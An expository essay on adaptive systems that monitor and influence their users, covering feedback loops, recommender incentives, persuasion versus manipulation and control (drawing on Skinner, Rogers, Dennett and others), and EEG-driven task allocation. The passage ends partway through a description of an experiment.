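# Influence and control in automated systems that monitor and respond to their users

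## Systems that watch people and act on them

Many automated systems observe the people who use them and act in ways that change what those people do. A car can track its driver's eyes and sound a warning. A video site picks the next clip based on what a viewer has already watched. Fitness apps, chatbots and some software that manages people at work operate the same way. Such a system is adaptive, meaning its behaviour changes with what it observes about the person. The person is the system's user, whether or not they chose to be. A user who runs a machine, such as a driver or a pilot, is also an operator.

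Engineers have long built machines that regulate physical things. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting and switches the heating on or off. In an adaptive system that acts on people, the user takes the place of the room. Unlike a room, people have opinions about what they should watch, how far they should run and whether they are fit to drive, so the subject belongs to ethics as much as to engineering.

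### The loop in five steps

Take an imaginary car that monitors a tired driver on a motorway at night.

1. Observe. A camera follows the driver's eyelids, and a sensor in the steering column records small movements of the wheel.
2. Model. Software turns these signals into an estimate of something that no sensor measures directly, say a 70 per cent chance that the driver is drowsy.
3. Choose. The software compares the actions open to it: stay silent, sound a chime, shake the seat, suggest the next rest stop, slow the car down.
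4. Act. The chime sounds.
5. Learn. The driver's response comes back through the same sensors. The eyes open and the steering steadies, or nothing changes, or the driver reaches over and turns the chime off.

The system acts, observes the driver's response and uses that response to select its next action. Engineers call this repeating cycle a feedback loop. The system's target is the state its designers set it to bring about, in this case an alert driver.

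The driver's response determines what the car does next. Within seconds, the car goes silent if the driver has woken up or gives a stronger warning if not. Unlike a simple alarm, the car can also use these responses to change the model over weeks, so that it goes straight to shaking the seat of a driver who dozes through chimes.

Feedback loops also differ in direction. The car uses negative feedback, which shrinks the gap it responds to, so the warnings stop once the driver is alert. Positive feedback amplifies the change it responds to. A viewer who enjoys one recommended clip may want another, the site supplies it, and each round gives the software better data for picking the next. Over months, such a loop may change the viewer's tastes.

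A fitness app, for example, records steps and pulse, estimates when the wearer is likely to heed a reminder, sends one, and registers whether a walk followed. A recommender, the software that chooses which videos, articles or products to show, works mostly from clicks, because asking people what they want is slow and they seldom answer. With a chatbot, the user's messages are the observations and its replies are the actions. *Never say never*, a 2026 study of physiotherapy motivation dialogues, lists earlier persuasive agents that advised on health or environmental sustainability, or motivated students to learn. It adds that the outcome may depend on an agent's manner, such as its confidence or warmth, as well as on its message. A chatbot therefore has far more actions to choose from than a car with a chime. What it learns may last only as long as the conversation, or much longer if the product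 stores a memory of the user.

### The user as the software's environment

Christopher Burr, Nello Cristianini and James Ladyman describe this loop in terms of decision theory. They define an "intelligent software agent" as any program that has a model of its environment, uses the model to choose actions that serve its goals, and updates the model from the results. The word "agent" does not imply consciousness. For a chess program, the environment is the board and the opponent's moves. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman focus on the case where the environment is a human user's behaviour. The agent chooses an action, such as a recommendation, and the user's response determines the agent's reward. The response also provides information about the user, which the agent uses to update its model before choosing again.

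How should the agent pick? The textbook rule is to maximise expected utility, where "utility" is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standard. Write *s* for the present state of the environment, *a* for an action and *s′* for a state that might follow. *P(s′ | a, s)* is the probability that *s′* follows if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, and *U(a, s′)* is the utility of that result. The expected utility of the action is then

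EU(a | s) = Σ P(s′ | a, s) × U(a, s′)

with the sum running over every state that might follow. In words: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the products, do the same for every available action, and take the action with the highest total. Real programs seldom work through the whole list. Most learn a shortcut, an estimate of the reward that an action tends to bring, and refine it by trial and error. People use shortcuts too, which will matter below.

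Suppose a video site can recommend either a sensational clip or a documentary. The site earns 2 cents in advertising if the user clicks on the clip, 3 cents for the documentary, and nothing if the user doesn't click. From past behaviour, the software estimates the chance of a click at 30 per cent for the clip and 10 per cent for the documentary. Suppose also that the next morning the user would score the clip at −1, the documentary at +5, and watching neither at 0.

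| Recommendation | Chance of a click | Expected utility for the agent | Expected utility for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensational clip | 0.30 | 0.30 × 2 = 0.6 | 0.30 × (−1) = −0.3 |
| Documentary | 0.10 | 0.10 × 3 = 0.3 | 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 |

The agent recommends the clip, although the user would have done better with the documentary. This happens because the software maximised one quantity and the user cares about another, without any malfunction or intent to harm. If only the user's score for the clip changed, to +2, its expected value to the user would rise to 0.6, the two rankings would agree, and the site would help the user by sifting a catalogue too large for anyone to search. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman therefore treat the relation as cooperation to the extent that the two utilities align and as competition to the extent that they do not.

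More data would not close the gap in the first case. The agent observes only clicks, so experience improves its estimate of the chance of a click but gives it no information about whether the user later regrets clicking. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman support the point with a 2012 experiment in which Hensinger, Flaounas and Cristianini trained a model on which headlines readers of several news sites clicked. They then used the preferences of the BBC's audience to score 33 news outlets, and the model ranked tabloids such as the *Daily Mirror* and the *Sun* above the BBC. One reading is that clicks reveal what people cannot resist rather than what they want. Another is that a reader may go to the BBC for its reliability and still sincerely enjoy a lurid headline. But the experiment does show that preferences inferred from clicks on a site can favour other outlets over the one its readers chose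 to visit, and a system that records only the clicks cannot determine which choice the readers would stand by.

### From gun-laying to captology

The idea of a person as one part of a feedback loop comes from military engineering, where the person originally controlled the machine rather than being controlled by it. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) traces the idea to the Second World War and the British electrical engineer Arnold Tustin, who studied how gunners aimed a power-driven gun. Tustin hoped that the relation between the gunner's movements and the aiming error would be roughly linear, so that existing automatic control theory could also describe the gunner.

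In the simplest set-up that McRuer and Krendel (1957) analysed in *Dynamic Response Of Human Operators*, a display shows the operator an error, the difference between where the machine is and where it should be. The operator moves a control to shrink the error, the machine responds, and the display shows what error remains. The operator's behaviour is hard to model because people adapt. Two British researchers had earlier thought a mathematical treatment of piloted flight almost impossible, because pilots would change the rules they followed from one aircraft to the next. McRuer and Krendel dealt with this by splitting the operator's output in two. One part varies linearly with the signal the operator sees, and simple equations can describe it for a given machine and task. They could describe the rest, which they called the remnant, only statistically. They warned that the description becomes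 more questionable as the task gets harder.

Other engineers preferred to simplify the operator's job. Birmingham and Taylor (1954), in *A Design Philosophy for Man-Machine Control Systems*, argued that operators respond more precisely and consistently when their tasks are simple, at least over short periods. They therefore said designers should build machines so that the human only has to act as a "simple amplifier". One of their methods, "quickening", immediately showed operators the effects of their actions.

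The phrase "human in the loop" grew out of this work. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, found its first clear appearance in print in a 1958 Naval Research Laboratory report. They object to how writers on AI ethics have since adopted it. They argue that the phrase combines two conflicting ideas, the human as a component of the system and the human as its overseer, and that current definitions keep the second without asking whether it is acceptable to treat a person as a component. But not all early engineers took such a cold view of the human operator. McRuer and Krendel called the pilot a component, but a sophisticated and knowledgeable one, and added that "in every sense he is in control."

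*The Human Operator in Control Systems* (Bekey, 1969) lists steering a car among its examples of man as an element in a control system. In that example, the driver corrects the car. In newer cars that monitor the driver, the driver still corrects the car, but the software also corrects the driver. Both systems rely on feedback, but in the newer one the person is controlled as well as being a controller.

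A second line of work began in the 1990s with persuasion. *Captology* (Fogg, 1997), a short proposal for a conference meeting, offered the newly coined word "captology" for the study of "Computers As Persuasive Technologies". Its modest examples were a CD-ROM that entices children to eat vegetables and a pocket organiser that helps students manage their money. Fogg's later book, *Persuasive Technology*, defines its subject as "any interactive computing system designed to change people's attitudes or behaviors".

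The word "designed" matters in that definition because persuasion requires intent. Fogg (1998), in *Persuasive Computers*, observed that a rainstorm makes people buy umbrellas. The storm does not persuade them, because no one intends the effect. On Fogg's account, machines have no intentions of their own either, so their intent comes from people, and it can have three sources. In the monitored car, it may come from the manufacturer who builds the warning system, from a haulage firm that installs it in its drivers' cabs, or from a driver who buys it to guard against their own bad habits. The same chime may sound in all three cases, but the driver who bought the system has asked for it, while the haulage firm's driver may have had no say.

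Fogg's criterion is hard to apply to a learning system. The designers of a recommender may intend only that people click more. If the software learns by trial and error that outrage produces clicks, and its users grow angrier, it has contributed to a change in attitude that no one designed. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman's model covers this case because it doesn't require any intent to change people's minds, only that the agent's reward depends on what the user does.

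Fogg also required that the technology be interactive, which excludes a good deal of ordinary advertising. The owner of a billboard that reads "Tired? Take a break" may hope to change drivers' behaviour, but the billboard shows every driver the same words, whether they pull over or speed up. An interactive technology responds to the person using it. The heart-rate monitor that Fogg described in 1998, a basic example, sounds an alarm whenever the wearer's pulse leaves a preset zone. A car that monitors its driver may sound a louder chime if the driver ignores the first one.

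### Kinds of influence

Influence, in the widest sense, is any effect a system has on what a user believes, wants or does. A user's decision, like a software agent's, involves a set of options, beliefs about them and a view of what each is worth. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman classify forms of influence by which of these parts of the user's decision the agent acts on.

Coercion gets someone to act by force, by threat or by removing the acceptable alternatives. For example, a car might limit its speed to walking pace until the driver has rested. Deception gets someone to act on something false, such as a warning about an engine fault that does not exist. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman use "trading" for offers that the software predicts will leave both sides better off. An insurer's discount for drivers who take regular breaks would be one. A nudge changes how options appear without removing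 any or changing the incentives much. It relies on the mental shortcuts that people use when time or attention is short, as when a car's navigation screen opens with the next rest stop already selected.

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman count all influence that is neither coercion nor deception as persuasion, including nudges. In a narrower sense, which is more useful for judging whether influence is legitimate, persuasion changes someone's mind or conduct through considerations that the person can weigh. The car persuades in this sense if it displays a trace of the last ten minutes of steering and the driver can see the drift. Manipulation is the hardest of these terms to define, and philosophers disagree about how to do so. Roughly, it is influence that is neither open persuasion nor coercion and that misuses the way a person decides. A message about the driver's children, timed for when the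 model predicts the least resistance, could count as manipulation even if every word of it were true.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as coercion in practice. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman regard a promotional video that the viewer cannot skip as a mild form of coercion. *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* reserves the word for removing meaningful options or making offers that people cannot refuse, and concludes that most recommender systems are not coercive. Spotify may suggest a song, for example, but the listener does not have to play it. By that standard, the unskippable video is probably annoying rather than coercive, as long as the viewer can get the same thing elsewhere.

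Knowing what kind of influence a system has does not settle how much power it has over the person. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman call the software the "controlling agent" and the user the "controlled agent" throughout, even where the user can leave and the attempt to influence them may well fail. By that usage, a chime exercises control even if the driver sleeps through it. Most people would want more than that before they called it control. A passenger who remarks that the driver looks tired has influenced the driver, and so has one who repeats it every minute, more loudly each time, and finally takes the keys, but only the second seems to have taken charge. Every adaptive system that acts on people influences its user, which leaves open what would make that influence control.

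## What separates control of a person from influence

A passenger who takes the driver's keys does something different in kind from one who mentions that the driver looks tired. Engineers use "control" in a strict sense that captures much of this difference. A control system, such as a thermostat, keeps a measurable quantity at or near a target by reducing the error, which is the gap between the quantity and the target. Engineers call anything else that moves the quantity a disturbance, and a control system is designed to cancel disturbances.

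### Holding a speed against a driver

Living Control Systems, a website about feedback and behaviour, describes how cruise control works. When the driver presses the "set" button, an electrical signal stores the car's current speed as the goal. The system then sends more fuel to the engine if the sensed speed drops below the goal and less if it rises above. When the car slows on a hill, the system adds fuel and the speed recovers. It works without any information about the hill because it responds only to the difference between the sensed speed and the goal. Designers build most such systems so that the operator, in this case the driver, can set the goal.

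Now let the car act on the driver instead of the engine. Suppose a driver is 20 km/h over a target speed that someone else has set, and each prompt from the car removes 40 per cent of whatever excess remains. After one prompt the excess is 12 km/h, after two it is 7.2, and it keeps falling towards zero. But perhaps the driver is hurrying home to a sick child, and adds back 5 km/h each round. Write *eₙ* for the excess after *n* rounds. Then

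eₙ₊₁ = 0.6 eₙ + 5

The excess stops changing when each prompt removes exactly what the driver adds, which is when 0.4*e* = 5, so *e* = 12.5 km/h. A driver in more of a hurry, who added 8 km/h each round, would stay at an excess of 20 km/h. The prompts have some effect, but the driver's reasons still affect the speed.

Engineers call this proportional control, because the correction is proportional to the error, and they have a standard remedy for the leftover excess. The system keeps a running total of past errors and pushes harder as the total grows, which is integral control. Suppose that in each round the car raises its pressure, *p*, by 5 per cent of the excess it has just measured, and that this pressure takes a further *p* km/h off the speed:

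pₙ₊₁ = pₙ + 0.05 eₙ

eₙ₊₁ = 0.6 eₙ + 5 − pₙ₊₁

| Round | Excess with prompts only | Excess when the driver adds 5 km/h | Excess when the car also raises its pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 12.8 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 14.1 | 10.2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 12.5 | 2.1 |
| Eventually | 0 | 12.5 | 0 |

The pressure keeps rising until the excess reaches zero, and by then it equals the 5 that the driver adds. If the driver adds 8, the pressure rises to 8 and the excess still falls to zero. So a better reason for hurrying no longer raises the car's final speed and only makes the car push back harder.

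This works only if the pressure has no limit. If the pressure is capped at 3, the excess speed settles at 5 km/h and the driver's reasons affect it again. A chime is limited in this way, because it can get only so loud and a determined driver can put up with it. A car that can cut its own throttle can apply far more pressure.

A system controls a user, in this sense, when it keeps adjusting its influence until it reaches its target, so that the user's contrary reasons make little difference to the outcome. It must keep responding to resistance by applying more pressure or trying another approach, but it doesn't need to use force or have any awareness.

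An engineer would call a parent's worry about a child a disturbance in this case, but people have targets of their own. Closed Loop, a periodical on control theory, gives the example of a baby who cries when the bath gets too hot. The behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner would have said that the temperature controls the crying. In control theory, the temperature the baby wants is also a cause, and if the baby develops a fever, water that was comfortable before becomes too cold. The driver and the car are therefore two controllers of the same speed. Like a heater and an air conditioner set to different temperatures in the same room, they work against each other, and the stronger one prevails.

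The car that wins this contest controls the speed, which the driver also cares about, but it does not control the driver. In *Elbow Room* (1984), Daniel Dennett says, roughly, that A controls B if A can put B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. A pilot controls a model aeroplane in this sense, because the pilot can make it climb, bank or land at will. To control the speeding driver, the car would have to be able to bring about far more of the driver's many normal states, such as singing, worrying and planning supper, and it can bring about almost none of them.

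### Resisting an influence, and noticing it

Bioethicists need to distinguish influence from control because a patient's consent may not count if someone else controlled the decision. In their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress find two conditions in virtually all theories of autonomy, which are liberty, meaning independence from controlling influences, and agency, the capacity to act intentionally. This definition of liberty doesn't specify which influences are controlling.

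Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the best-known answer in 1986, which *Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby, 2012) sets out and criticises. They place influences on a continuum from controlling to non-controlling. Coercion, which they define as influence by an irresistible threat of harm, is at the controlling end, and rational persuasion, by reason and argument, is at the other. They call nearly everything between the two manipulation, and they think that "some manipulative influences are controlling" while others leave room for autonomous action. Whether manipulation is controlling depends on how hard the person finds it to resist and how far it interferes with their understanding of what they are doing.

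The case of Carol Doe, which *Beyond Autonomy* (Bloche, 1996) takes from court records, shows how much it can matter whether a person can resist pressure. In 1988, in the fifth month of pregnancy, Doe learned at a New York hospital that she had HIV. By her account, the head of obstetrics told her that it would be wrong not to have an abortion and that she could no longer receive care at the hospital's clinic for high-risk pregnancies. She had an abortion elsewhere three weeks later and then sued. The doctor described a much less directive conversation. Bloche points out that recommending an abortion but leaving the decision to her would have fitted the accepted practice of the time. If the doctor had also threatened to end her care, her agreement could hardly have counted as consent.

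Some critics whom Bloche cites go further, arguing that the relationship between such a patient and her counsellor is so unequal that even plain advice coerces. That seems too strong as a general rule, since it would leave doctors unable to recommend anything to a frightened patient. But the critics are right that how easily someone can resist an influence depends on more than the words used. A car owner can easily ignore the car's chime, but a haulage driver will find it harder if the employer receives a log of every chime.

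Blumenthal-Barby mainly objects that the test of resistance misses hidden influence. The worry is that when someone conceals an option or plants a subconscious cue, the person never knows there is anything to resist, however weak the influence. Suppose the speeding car's display quietly overstated the speed. The driver would ease off, satisfied, and there would be no 5 km/h to cancel. A weak influence can then bring about its whole target, because the driver's contrary reasons never counteract it.

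The test of understanding identifies some of these cases, but according to Blumenthal-Barby it also includes too many others. The English explorer Martin Frobisher shipped home fool's gold, believing it was gold. He badly misunderstood what he was doing, but nobody would say that someone else controlled his voyages.

Smids (2012), in *The Voluntariness of Persuasive Technology*, applies similar ideas to machines and treats hidden influence as a separate category. Coercive technologies control users by direct force or a credible threat, while manipulative technologies control them through influences they are not aware of and cannot control. To judge whether a change in behaviour was voluntary, Smids asks whether external influences controlled the user and whether the user acted intentionally. These two checks closely match the textbook's liberty and agency. They work well in easy cases. A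 driver who understands the chime's purpose and decides to slow down passes both, and a driver whose throttle the car has cut passes neither. The checks work less well for a user who acts intentionally, knows of the influence and feels no pressure, because the system has already changed what the user wants.

### Skinner, Rogers and control that nobody resists

Skinner built much of his social philosophy on cases like that. He debated them with the psychotherapist Carl Rogers at a meeting of the American Psychological Association in Chicago in September 1956, an exchange Dooley describes in detail in *Kuhn and Psychology*. Skinner said that most people condemn coercion and compulsion but permit inducement and persuasion. He thought all four were techniques of control that differed only in how effective or conspicuous they were, and that people accept the weak or inconspicuous ones because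 these preserve an illusion of choice. The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record* (2021) reproduces his statement in the debate that science increases our power to "influence, change, mold—in a word, control—human behavior".

Rogers argued that psychologists' science could not justify controlling people, though he didn't dispute that they could do it. An engineer can work out the best way to build a bridge, but the decision to build it comes from outside engineering. In the same way, a science of behaviour can compare methods of control but cannot establish that anyone should use them. Rogers also drew on his practice as a therapist, reporting that clients became submissive and rigid when their therapists controlled them, and more open and creative when their therapists refused to.

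Skinner replied that the second group of clients had merely changed controllers, because when a therapist lets go, control passes to the other forces in the client's life. Dooley concludes that the two men had different conceptions of psychology and that each dismissed the other's facts. That is fair but incomplete, because a second debate, in 1962, showed that they also disagreed about what counts as control. In that conversation, released on cassette as *A Dialogue on Education and Control* (Rogers and Skinner, 1976), Skinner complained that Rogers's examples of control were all either surreptitious or unusually powerful. By control, Skinner meant "any contribution which is made toward determining a man's action". This included wages, policing and schooling, as well as influences that people noticed and ones that often failed, as when a pupil plays truant.

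If every contribution is control, then the remark about tiredness and the seizure of the keys are both control, and we need a new word for what the second passenger did. In the same conversation, Skinner himself distinguished control that forces people to do what they don't want from control that influences what they want. He said that societies were moving towards the second kind, and that this was a change for the better.

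In *The Significance of Free Will* (1996), the philosopher Robert Kane distinguished constraining control from covert non-constraining control. Under constraining control, people act against their will and know it. Under covert non-constraining control, the controller arranges things so that people want what the controller wants them to want. They act gladly, meet no obstacle and feel free. Kane's model was *Walden Two*, Skinner's 1948 novel about a planned community whose residents do whatever they choose, because its founder has arranged for them to choose well. Kane thought this left people without the ultimate say over their own aims that free will requires.

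In an interview in DBNL, a digital library of Dutch literature, Skinner asks why people do not fight control that leaves them feeling free. Such control is hard to detect with any test that looks for resistance, because the residents have nothing to resist. Telling them about the method may not help much either, since they would judge it by standards it gave them. One has to ask instead what would happen if a resident came to want something else.

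### Four dimensions of general control

The cases so far differ in more than the strength of the influence. Four things matter in distinguishing control from influence, and each can vary independently.

Scope is how much of a person's conduct the system covers. Cruise control covers only driving speed, while an assistant that manages someone's diary, messages, shopping and news covers much of their life, even if it influences each part only slightly.

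Hold is how well the control stands up to resistance. It can be measured by how much a push from the driver raises the final excess speed. With prompts alone, a push of 5 km/h raises it by 12.5 km/h, and with unlimited pressure the same push has no effect. Hidden influence can also contribute to hold, because a system can keep control of an outcome by preventing resistance as well as by overcoming it.

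The third dimension is whether the control follows the person's own goals. The test is whether, when the person changes their mind for reasons of their own, the system changes its target to match or tries to change the person back. Current agreement between the target and the person's wishes isn't enough, since a system can produce it by influencing those wishes. The test is hard to apply after a system has shaped someone for years, and some theorists doubt that guidance and manipulation can be distinguished even in principle.

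The last factor is exit, which is whether the person can end the arrangement without unreasonable loss. An "off" button may not provide exit if pressing it means losing their job or their access to everyone they know.

As a working definition, general control is strong control that extends beyond an agreed task to much of what a person does or wants, and that the person cannot easily end. The definition deliberately leaves out whose ends the control serves, so a controller with excellent intentions can still have general control. Whether the control serves the person's own ends affects how bad it is and how likely the person is to ever want to leave.

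The term isn't established, and the accounts above each cover only part of it. Faden, Beauchamp and King's scale measures the degree of hold over a single decision, such as consent to an operation. Kane's concept of covert control concerns where people's ends come from. The closest match is a scheme that Kearns laid out in a poster for Florida State University, in which an agent controls a state of affairs to the degree that the agent's wanting it causes it, in the normal way, and makes it probable. Control can vary in effectiveness, fineness and extent. For example, a tightrope walker reliably stays up (effectiveness), makes tiny adjustments (fineness) and governs many facts about body and rope at once (extent). Effectiveness is close to hold, and extent is close to scope. Fineness has no counterpart among the four dimensions, though a recommender that can choose among a million videos has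 more of it than a chime. Kearns's scheme also fits control of objects such as ropes, so it doesn't need the other two dimensions, but an account of controlling people does because people have ends of their own and may want to leave.

### A friend, a coach and a planner

Suppose Ana has a friend who wins nearly every argument with her, always by giving good reasons. Over the years she changes her job, her diet and her vote on this friend's advice. The friend influences Ana but doesn't control her, because her contrary reasons would change the outcome. If she had known something that told against the new job, the case for it would have failed, and an honest friend would have dropped it. She follows the advice so often because she seldom has better reasons than her friend does. An observer who only counted outcomes might miss this and conclude that the friend runs her life.

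The case is harder if the friend settled on the conclusion beforehand. This friend never tells Ana anything false, but leaves out whatever points the other way and keeps trying new arguments until she agrees. She can weigh each argument, yet the series works like the rising pressure in the speeding car. In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, Rosenberg (2026) expects companies to build something similar: simulated salespeople in smart glasses that talk with a customer, discover the customer's reservations and work to overcome them. This is a forecast by the head of an AI company, and experiments are needed to find out how reliably machines can steer people. If they can do so reliably, keeping to good reasons won't be enough to rule out control. One would also have to know whether anything Ana might say would make the persuader give up.

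A runner who keeps skipping training might pay for a coaching app with one target, three runs a week. The app sends reminders. If the runner ignores them, it sends more, and then it starts keeping part of a deposit, a larger part each time, until the runner does the three runs. This is control in the full engineering sense. The runner is paying for the app to overcome their reasons for skipping a run. It isn't general control, because the app deals only with running and the runner can lower the target to two runs or cancel.

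If cancelling the app takes a week's notice, the runner has guarded against quitting on a passing mood without giving up much else, and most people would call that a sensible use of freedom. With ten years' notice, the runner who signed up would be committing a rather different person to the agreement. If the app also began to manage sleep, drink and friendships because all of these affect running, it would have gone beyond the agreed task, however well the runs were going. There is no exact point at which coaching becomes control. The words "much" and "readily" in the definition are vague, and probably have to be.

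Skinner wanted to defend the benevolent planner. Frazier, the founder in *Walden Two*, wants the residents to flourish. Suppose that they do. His control covers nearly everything they do, and it is reliable because their upbringing removes most resistance before it starts. If a resident began to want something that Frazier thought bad for the community, he would treat the wish as a fault in the design and correct it. A resident might be allowed to leave, but leaving is a poor option for someone whose every preference was formed for life inside. Frazier therefore has general control over the residents, even though he is kind.

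The case for accepting such a planner is better than it first sounds. Rottschaefer argues in *B.F. Skinner and the Grand Inquisitor* that we should consider Skinner's offer of success in reaching our goals in return for handing responsibility for our lives to a technological elite. Skinner also replied to Rogers that people do not become free of influence when the planner gives up control, because parents, employers and advertisers continue to shape them, with less skill and often with worse motives. Anyone who objects to Frazier therefore has to explain why this unplanned influence is better.

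The best answer is that the muddle does not push a person toward any single goal. Parents and advertisers pull in different directions, a person can play one off against another, and nobody can cancel every contrary wish. The muddle can also be horrible, and some people would surely do better under Frazier. But Frazier can make mistakes about what is good for people, and he has removed the discontent that would reveal them. His motives are also open to question. Time's *Skinner's Utopia* quotes him admitting that in his early experiments he felt a "frenzied, selfish desire to dominate" and raged when his subjects failed to do as he predicted.

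Outside fiction, the planner usually works for someone else. A text in the *Library of the History of Autism Research, Behaviorism & Psychiatry* contrasts the fictional Frazier, who founded an equal society from nothing, with real behavioural technologists, who advise the people already running prisons and classrooms. The technologists' techniques then serve the objectives those people already have.

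### Prediction, causes and control

Rogers, in *Implications of Recent Advances in Prediction and Control of Behavior*, described psychology as becoming an "if-then" science, which finds that certain behaviour predictably follows from certain conditions. Software that can predict how a person will behave under given conditions can control that behaviour if it can also set the conditions.

The argument depends on its last step, because prediction doesn't give control without the power to set the conditions. Astronomers can predict eclipses to the second but cannot change them. Ana's friend may know for certain that she will refuse an oyster, but this knowledge gives the friend no control over her choice. Control is also possible without prediction. Cruise control holds a car's speed without predicting hills, and the car that raised its pressure did so without a model of why the driver was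 hurrying.

Prediction makes control easier and harder to notice, because a system that knows how someone will respond can choose an approach they won't resist. In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Dennett (2019) argues that people who want to stay free need to keep some of their thinking private from anyone who would control them, but don't need to be absolutely unpredictable, since a reliable person can still be in charge of their own life.

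A more sweeping objection is that all behaviour has causes, so the line between control and influence marks nothing real. On this view, genes and upbringing made Ana what she is, so there is no special reason to worry about an app. *Just Deserts*, a Philosophy Now review of a book in which Dennett and the philosopher Gregg Caruso debate each other, describes a version of this objection. Caruso imagines a woman, Elizabeth, who kills a man named Donald because neuroscientists are steering her through a brain implant. The murder isn't her fault, and Caruso thinks we are all in her position because forces beyond our control have shaped us. Dennett calls this nonsense, since neither other people nor "our past" controls us as the neuroscientists control Elizabeth.

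Dennett's reason is that causation and control are different. He compares ballistic trajectories with remote control. A gunner causes a shell to fly where it does, but cannot correct for a gust of wind once the shell has left the barrel. The operator of a remotely piloted aircraft can see the gust's effect and steer against it. A person's past is like the gunner. It had effects, perhaps very large ones, but it does not adjust to what the person does today. Neuroscientists who are watching the person can make such adjustments through the implant, and an adaptive system with a target also adjusts to what the person does.

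Caruso could accept all this and still deny that anyone deserves punishment, since his argument requires only that the causes of our actions lie beyond our control. Even if nobody deserves blame, the difference between Elizabeth's childhood and her implant matters to her in practice, because a surgeon can remove the implant.

The fact that behaviour has causes does not establish how anyone should use them. In a 1971 essay on chomsky.info, Noam Chomsky singled out the "therefore" in Skinner's argument that heredity and reinforcement fully determine conduct, and therefore we should control conduct in the common interest. That conclusion requires a further premise about who should decide what the common interest is. The would-be controllers' conduct also has causes, so the fact that conduct is caused gives them no special authority over anyone else's.

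In 1962 Rogers asked Skinner what it would mean to tell a freedom rider, one of the activists who rode buses into the American South to defy segregation, that conditioning had sent them there. Skinner answered that the rider's culture had taught a certain kind of martyrdom, and that other cultures would never produce such people. If he was right, and a similar story explains the police who arrested the riders, then both sides acted from causes they didn't choose. But only the police were maintaining a target, segregated seating, and adding pressure whenever someone departed from it. The riders had reasons to oppose segregated seating and kept coming despite the pressure.

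## Reading the operator's state

A system that keeps a person at a target state has to measure how far the person is from it. Cruise control can measure speed directly with a sensor, but a system that regulates attention, fatigue or mood has to infer the person's state from other measurements, and it will sometimes act on a person because the inference was wrong.

### From signals to states

Many systems use electroencephalography (EEG), which records faint voltages from the brain through electrodes on the scalp. Software separates the recording into frequency bands and calculates the power in each. The most relevant bands here are theta (roughly 4 to 8 cycles per second), alpha (8 to 13) and beta (13 to 22). Beta power tends to rise as people become more alert, and alpha power tends to fall as a task becomes more demanding. Other systems monitor the heart, skin, eyes, or behaviour such as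 steering.

Behaviour is often the easiest sign of an operator's state to record, but it reveals little about someone who supervises an automated machine. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues point out in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* that such an operator may be thinking hard while doing almost nothing a computer could count.

Kulkarni and Kuber (2026), in *Detecting and Improving Human Cognitive State in Real-Time Using Data-Driven Adaptive Systems*, reviewed 27 studies of systems that read a person's mental state and respond to it. They recommend a main marker for each state and further signs to confirm it, for example:

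| State | Main marker | Confirming signs |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | Share of time the eyes are closed | Alpha and theta power rise, heart rate falls |
| Mental workload | Ratio of theta to alpha power | Pupils widen |
| Stress | Skin conducts electricity better | Time between heartbeats varies less |
| Pleasant emotion | Difference in alpha power between the left and right front of the head | Facial muscles become more active |

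Confirming signs are necessary because most markers respond to several states. Alpha power and pupil width each change with six different states, and a steadier heartbeat could mean stress, concentration or a heavy workload.

Some systems infer the operator's state by applying a fixed threshold to a marker, such as treating a theta-to-alpha ratio above 1.2 as high workload. Others learn from labelled examples, but Kulkarni and Kuber found that many studies take the labels from the signals themselves. If researchers define high workload as high theta, a program that detects high theta will score well whether or not the operator was working hard.

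### The biocybernetic loop

Automation can leave an operator with nothing to do but watch, and people who only watch tend to react more slowly when something goes wrong. In the 1990s, researchers at NASA built a system that handed work back when the operator's attention seemed to drift. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, described it as a biocybernetic loop, a feedback loop in which a signal from the body determines how much of the task the machine does. The signal that worked best was

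engagement index = beta power / (alpha power + theta power)

Suppose an operator's beta, alpha and theta readings are 12, 10 and 10. The index is 12/20, or 0.6. If the operator relaxes and the readings change to 8, 12 and 12, the index falls to 8/24, or 0.33.

Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, gives the clearest account of how the loop ran:

1. Four electrodes on the top and back of the head record the EEG.
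2. Software calculates the index over a 40-second window and updates it every two seconds.
3. If the index is falling, the computer switches off the automation of a tracking task, and the operator has to keep a drifting marker on target with a joystick.
4. If the index is rising, the computer takes the task back and the operator only watches.
5. The change of role alters the operator's brain activity, and the cycle repeats.

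This is negative feedback, since each switch should push engagement back the other way. Pope and colleagues also ran the loop in reverse, giving people the joystick when engagement rose and taking it away when it fell. An index that tracked engagement should produce quick, regular switching under the normal rule and long, erratic gaps between switches under the reversed one. Of the candidates they tried, the formula above fitted this pattern best. The test shows that the index responds to the change of task, but it doesn't establish that the index measures engagement, because people who take up a joystick also start moving a hand, and that movement alone could change the index.

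The original study had only six participants, so Freeman repeated it with 36 students, who alternated between the two rules every four minutes. The formula again produced more switches under negative feedback, and two rival formulas showed no consistent pattern. Tracking error averaged 11.07 under negative feedback, about 8 per cent lower than the 12.03 under positive feedback, though technical problems limited this comparison to 18 people. Oddly, the improvement did not depend significantly on which formula was used.

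### Whose brain sets the schedule?

People may simply track better when they get frequent short turns at the joystick. Earlier experiments had found such a benefit from fixed schedules that ignored the operator's brain activity. Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001), in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, therefore divided 36 people into three groups. In the first, each person's own EEG switched the task. In the second, each person was "yoked" to someone in the first group and received the same sequence of switches. The third group received random sequences.

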